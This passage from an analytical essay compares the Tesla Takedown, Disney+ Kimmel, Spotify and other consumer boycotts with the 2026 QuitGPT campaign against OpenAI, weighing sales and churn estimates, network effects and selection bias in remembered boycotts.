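Spotify replied that the advertisements did not break its rules. They had stopped by January 2026, which the company attributed to the end of the government's campaign. ICE's GPT-4 tool also disappeared during a boycott, with no sign that the boycott was the reason. Spotify's subscribers rose from 276 million in June 2025 to 290 million in December, and Ek kept his investment in Helsing.

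### Tesla, 2025

A campaign called Tesla Takedown began in February 2025, when Musk was running the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting federal jobs and spending for Trump. It organised protests outside showrooms and asked people to sell their Teslas and Tesla shares. The organisers wanted to weaken Musk by reducing his wealth, and did not offer to end the campaign in return for any one decision.

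Economists have studied Tesla's losses more carefully than those of any other company in this section. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in American counties from March 2020 to April 2025. They reasoned that Musk's politics would put off Democrats more than Republicans, while other problems, such as an ageing range of cars, should affect both groups about equally. They took October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter, as the turning point.

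Imagine one county where everyone votes Democratic and another where everyone votes Republican. Until October 2022, monthly Tesla registrations in the Democratic county were pulling ahead by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 vehicles every month. Afterwards the gap shrank by about 0.05 a month. The difference between those trends is 0.195, and it builds up over time. After two years, the Democratic county would be registering nearly five fewer Teslas a month for every 10,000 vehicles than if the old trend had continued:

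0.195 × 24 = 4.7

Registrations of other electric and hybrid cars changed by almost exactly the same amount as Tesla's, but in the opposite direction. This suggests that Democrats who rejected Tesla mostly bought a similar car from another company.

Nationally, this method gave an estimate of 1.02 million lost sales by April 2025. Gillingham and colleagues also compared Tesla's sales with those of other electric and hybrid cars in each county, a method that did not assume the old trend would continue. It gave an estimate of 1.26 million. The two estimates equal 67 and 83 per cent of Tesla's actual sales in that period.

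Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars, and the study implies that without Musk's politics it would have averaged more than a million a year. Gillingham replied that Tesla had planned for higher sales and was building the factories to match. That shows Tesla could have made the cars, but not that people would have bought them. CleanTechnica's *Study Showing Elon Musk Politics Cost Tesla 1 Million Sales Is Wrong* (2025) rejected the estimate outright.

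The study's most doubtful assumption is that, without Musk, Democrats and Republicans would have changed their minds about Tesla and its competitors at the same pace. Many new electric models went on sale after 2022, and they were most likely to attract people who already wanted an electric car, a disproportionately Democratic group. The method would count some of those sales as ones Tesla lost because of Musk. But the change in Democratic counties was large, and even a third of the lower estimate would be more than 300,000 cars.

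The estimate also covers much more than the boycott. Its period begins more than two years before Tesla Takedown, and only the last three months overlap with the campaign. Most of the people it counts decided on their own not to buy a Tesla.

### Did German drivers turn against Tesla?

Germany offers a cleaner test because Musk had no role in its government that might have affected sales in other ways. He endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in December 2024. Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert (2026), in *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour*, compared Tesla registrations in 400 districts. Before the endorsement, sales had moved in parallel in districts with high and low AfD support. Afterwards, a district with notably higher AfD support than another (by one standard deviation) had about 18 per cent more sales relative to it.

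This comparison shows that Tesla's customers had divided along political lines, but not whether the company lost sales overall. To estimate the overall effect, Buggle and colleagues combined the sales of other electric car brands into a benchmark that resembled Tesla's past sales. In the first half of 2025, Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars than the benchmark predicted, or 63 per cent fewer.

People who bought another electric brand instead of a Tesla would have inflated the estimated shortfall by raising the sales of the brands used for comparison. If every lost customer did this, the true loss would be half the estimate, or 6,500 cars. A different way of weighting the brands gave a loss of more than 23,000. Buggle and colleagues are right to call this part of their evidence suggestive, because the range is so wide.

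Tesla's German registrations were also falling before Musk's endorsement in December 2024. They dropped from about 63,700 in 2023 to 37,600 in 2024 and 19,390 in 2025, according to ClubAlfa's *Elon Musk turned Tesla into the most boycottable car brand*. The endorsement came too late to explain the 41 per cent fall in 2024. EUfactcheck attributed Tesla's decline in Europe more to competition and model changes than to a boycott.

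One of those explanations, that some customers were waiting for a new version of the Model Y, has become less convincing. Tesla was switching its factories to the new version of the car, its best-seller, in early 2025. It was widely available a year later, yet Electrek reported that European registrations in January 2026 were another 17 per cent lower. Whatever the mix of causes, Tesla's losses in Europe have lasted far longer than the spike in ChatGPT uninstalls.

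Buggle and colleagues also looked at advertisements for used Teslas and found that owners in districts that favoured the Green Party were no more likely than other owners to put their cars up for sale after the endorsement. People who disliked Musk avoided buying a Tesla, but few who already owned one seem to have disliked him enough to take on the trouble and expense of selling it.

ChatGPT's subscribers already have the product, as Tesla's owners do, but they pay for it every month and can easily leave. Even a mild dislike of OpenAI could therefore be enough to make someone cancel. That person can also resubscribe at any time, however, whereas someone who buys a BMW instead of a Tesla is unlikely to buy another car for years.

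Early in 2025, Tesla's investors pleaded with Musk to spend less time on DOGE and more on the company, according to Fortune (2025). He left the government at the end of May, but his temporary position was due to expire around then anyway. In August he endorsed the AfD again before a regional election. If losing hundreds of thousands of sales did not keep Musk out of politics, QuitGPT's supporters can't assume that a few hundred thousand cancellations would change Brockman's mind.

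### Disney+, September 2025

Disney's television network ABC took *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* off the air on 17 September 2025, after Kimmel made remarks related to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened action against the network. Techdirt's *Cowardly Disney Caves To Brendan Carr’s Bogus Censorial Threats, Pulling Jimmy Kimmel* (2025) was typical of the angrier coverage. People began cancelling Disney's two main streaming services, Disney+ and Hulu. One was the radio host Howard Stern, who wanted to object "with the pocketbook" (Smith, *Howard Stern says he’s canceling Disney Plus*, 2025).

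Disney met the protesters' only demand in less than a week, announcing on 22 September that Kimmel would return.

TheWrap's *Disney+ and Hulu Cancellation Rates Doubled Amid Jimmy Kimmel Suspension Saga* reported estimates from Antenna, which tracks subscriptions in the United States. In the month of Kimmel's suspension, about 3 million people cancelled Disney+, up from a recent monthly average of 1.2 million, and 4.1 million cancelled Hulu, up from 1.9 million. Monthly churn, the share of subscribers who left, rose from 4 to 8 per cent at Disney+ and from 5 to 10 per cent at Hulu.

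Antenna declined to blame the suspension for all of the extra cancellations, about 4 million across the two services, and there were other possible causes. StreamTV Insider's *Did the Kimmel kerfuffle cause Disney+, Hulu churn to double?* noted that churn had risen at nearly every large streaming service. Some of them had raised their prices, and sports fans may have been changing subscriptions for the start of the American football season. MediaPost pointed out that Disney also announced a price rise on 23 September, a day after the suspension ended. The 4 million may also count some people twice, because many had both services.

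A rough comparison shows how much this matters. HBO Max had no boycott and had not raised its prices that year, but its churn rose by two percentage points in September, from 7 to 9 per cent. If Disney+ would have had the same rise anyway, only two of its four extra points need explaining. Antenna's figures imply that Disney+ had about 37.5 million subscribers of the kind it tracks:

- 3 million ÷ 0.08 = 37.5 million subscribers
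- 37.5 million × 0.02 = 750,000 extra cancellations

The 750,000 extra cancellations are less than half the 1.8 million in the simpler calculation, and some were probably a response to the price rise. They still amount to about 2 per cent of those subscribers in one month, whereas QuitGPT's organisers claim 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT's over about three months.

The losses did not last. An unnamed person familiar with Disney told TheWrap that cancellations had quickly subsided, that some customers had come back, and that Antenna's churn figures were higher than Disney's own. Disney+ had 4.04 million American sign-ups in November, nearly twice as many as in October, according to MediaPost's *Major Streamers Gain Sign-ups In November*.

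Disney reported that Disney+ had 132 million subscribers worldwide at the end of the quarter that included the boycott, 3.8 million more than three months earlier. Disney+ and Hulu together gained 12.4 million subscriptions. But the company had predicted in August that the total would rise by more than 10 million, mostly because of a deal with the cable company Charter, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Streaming and parks shine for Disney in Q4*. Disney's total is therefore weak evidence of how Americans reacted to the suspension, and OpenAI's worldwide user figures have the same limitation.

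Disney could see the cancellations as they happened, so they may well have influenced its decision. But hundreds of entertainers had also signed an open letter, and politicians from both parties had criticised Carr. The argument over why Disney acted continued for many months after the cancellations. In June 2026, Bob Iger, who was chief executive at the time of the suspension, was still discussing whether it had been political (Swann, 2026, *Was Jimmy Kimmel's Suspension Politically Motivated?*).

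### The campaigns side by side

Spotify appears twice in the table because its two rounds of protest had different demands and results.

| Campaign | Who was asked to act | How easy it was to switch | How specific the demand was | How long the drop lasted | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeleteUber, 2017 | Riders | Easy where Lyft operated | Specific: leave Trump's council | Surge of deletions lasted days; later effect unclear | Kalanick left the council after five days |
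| DeleteFacebook, 2018 | Users | Hard | No agreed demand | No clear drop in North America | Limited outside apps' access to data |
| Stop Hate for Profit, 2020 | Advertisers | Fairly hard for small firms, easier for large ones | Ten demands | One month for many companies | Made some changes, mostly later |
| Spotify, 2022 | Subscribers and musicians | Easy for listeners | Specific: drop Joe Rogan | No visible drop | Kept Rogan and added Covid notices |
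| Spotify, 2025 | Subscribers and musicians | Easy for listeners | Specific on ICE advertisements, less so on Ek's investment | No visible drop | Defended the advertisements, which later ended |
| Tesla, 2025 | Buyers, owners and shareholders | Easy for buyers, costly for owners | Broad: weaken Musk | More than a year in Europe | Musk left DOGE but stayed in politics |
| Disney+, 2025 | Subscribers | Easy to cancel, but no other service had the same shows | Specific: bring back Kimmel | About a month | Brought him back within a week |
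| QuitGPT, 2026 | Subscribers and free users | Easy | Specific at first, broader by March | Uninstalls had mostly subsided by April | Changed the Pentagon contract; made no promise about donations |

The last column lists what each company did during or after the protest, whether or not the protest was the reason. OpenAI, for example, changed its contract after criticism from many people who weren't involved in QuitGPT.

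The table shows little sign that companies give in once they have lost enough customers. Tesla's chief executive carried on despite the biggest measured loss, while Uber's gave in within days, after the company had lost about one rider in 200. Neither Uber nor Disney could have known how many more customers would leave, and fear of what might happen next may have mattered more to both companies than the money they had already lost.

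Ease of switching does not predict the result either. Listeners could move from Spotify to Apple Music about as easily as riders could move from Uber to Lyft, but Spotify, unlike Uber, had no visible losses.

### Do companies give in faster when they can reverse one decision?

Both quick successes involved a decision that the company or its chief executive could reverse immediately. Kalanick only had to resign from a council, and Disney to put a programme back on the air. Both reversals were public, so the protesters knew when to stop.

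Spotify is the obvious counterexample. It could have dropped Rogan or the ICE advertisements just as quickly, and it refused both times. Of the seven earlier campaigns, four made a demand of this kind, and two of those four succeeded. If the two successes had fallen at random among the seven, both would have landed in that group of four fairly often:

4/7 × 3/6 = 2/7, or about 29 per cent

The pattern is weak evidence because it would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time, and because it is easy to find some pattern in seven cases after looking at the results.

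Still, a company that can end a protest with a single cheap decision has little reason to hold out. Kalanick's seat on the council earned Uber nothing directly, and Disney already had Kimmel under contract. Dropping Rogan would have meant giving up a podcast that Spotify had paid a great deal for. The ICE advertisements fit this explanation less well, since Spotify could surely have done without the revenue. It may have worried more about offending the Trump administration, or about having to judge every future government advertisement.

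QuitGPT's original demand was specific, but nobody could meet it by reversing a decision. The Brockmans had already given the $25 million, so the organisers could only ask for a promise about future donations. Kalanick could show the public that he had resigned, whereas Brockman would have had to keep such a promise for years before anyone could be sure of it.

The Pentagon contract was closer to the Uber and Disney cases, because OpenAI could ask to change the wording straight away, and did so within days. But customers could not read the contract to check whether OpenAI had really given in, whereas Disney's customers could see Kimmel on television.

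### Did network effects protect Facebook?

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it, and Facebook's are strong. Someone who leaves a group of 50 friends loses touch with 49 people on the site, while each of them loses touch with only one. All 50 might be happy to move to another site together, but none of them wants to go first.

This helps explain why Facebook kept its users in 2018 and why its advertisers returned in 2020. The advertisers wanted to reach Facebook's users, who were still on the platform.

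ChatGPT has few network effects of this kind. Its answers don't get worse for someone whose friends switch to Claude. Switching takes some effort, but no more when friends stay. Colleagues who share an account or a set of instructions at work are a partial exception.

Uber falls in between. More riders attract more drivers, which shortens everyone's wait. But a rider in New York could rely on Lyft as long as it had enough drivers, and many people had both apps. ChatGPT users can also keep two chatbots on their phones.

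Network effects can't explain why Spotify kept its subscribers, though. Listeners could hear nearly all of the same songs elsewhere, and their friends' choices made little difference. Many of them may have cared more about their playlists than about Rogan or Ek. ChatGPT also lacked network effects, so people could leave without giving up much, but they still needed a reason that would matter to them for longer than the news coverage lasted.

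Cars have hardly any network effects now that many other brands can use Tesla's chargers. According to ClubAlfa, a German survey found that people saw Tesla as much easier to replace than the big technology companies, and that far more of them planned to avoid Tesla than any other American brand. For most people, replacing a chatbot is probably more like replacing a Tesla than leaving Facebook.

### Famous boycotts are a biased sample

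These campaigns were all famous, so they are a poor guide to how boycotts usually turn out. People remember boycotts that worked or caused an uproar and forget most of the others. Brayden King's study had the same problem because it looked at boycotts reported in major newspapers, and the campaigns compared here are an even narrower selection.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose activists call for 1,000 boycotts, and 40 of them succeed. Reporters and researchers remember half of the successes but only 5 per cent of the failures:

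| | All boycotts | Remembered boycotts |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 40 | 20 |
| Failed | 960 | 48 |
| Success rate | 4% | 29% |

In this example, one in 25 boycotts succeeds, but anyone who studied only the 68 remembered ones would conclude that about two in seven do. That is also the success rate among the seven earlier campaigns here.

The measurements are biased too, toward boycotts that coincided with a visible change in business. Antenna's figures on Disney+ made headlines because cancellations had doubled, and economists studied Tesla because its sales were already unusual. Researchers are less likely to study a boycott that had no apparent effect on sales, unless it was well known for some other reason.

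With about 17,000 sign-ups in early February 2026, QuitGPT looked more like 2010's "Quit Facebook Day" than like DeleteUber. In May 2010, more than 30,000 people pledged to delete their Facebook accounts on that day because of changes to the site's privacy settings. Facebook had over 400 million users at the time and kept growing.
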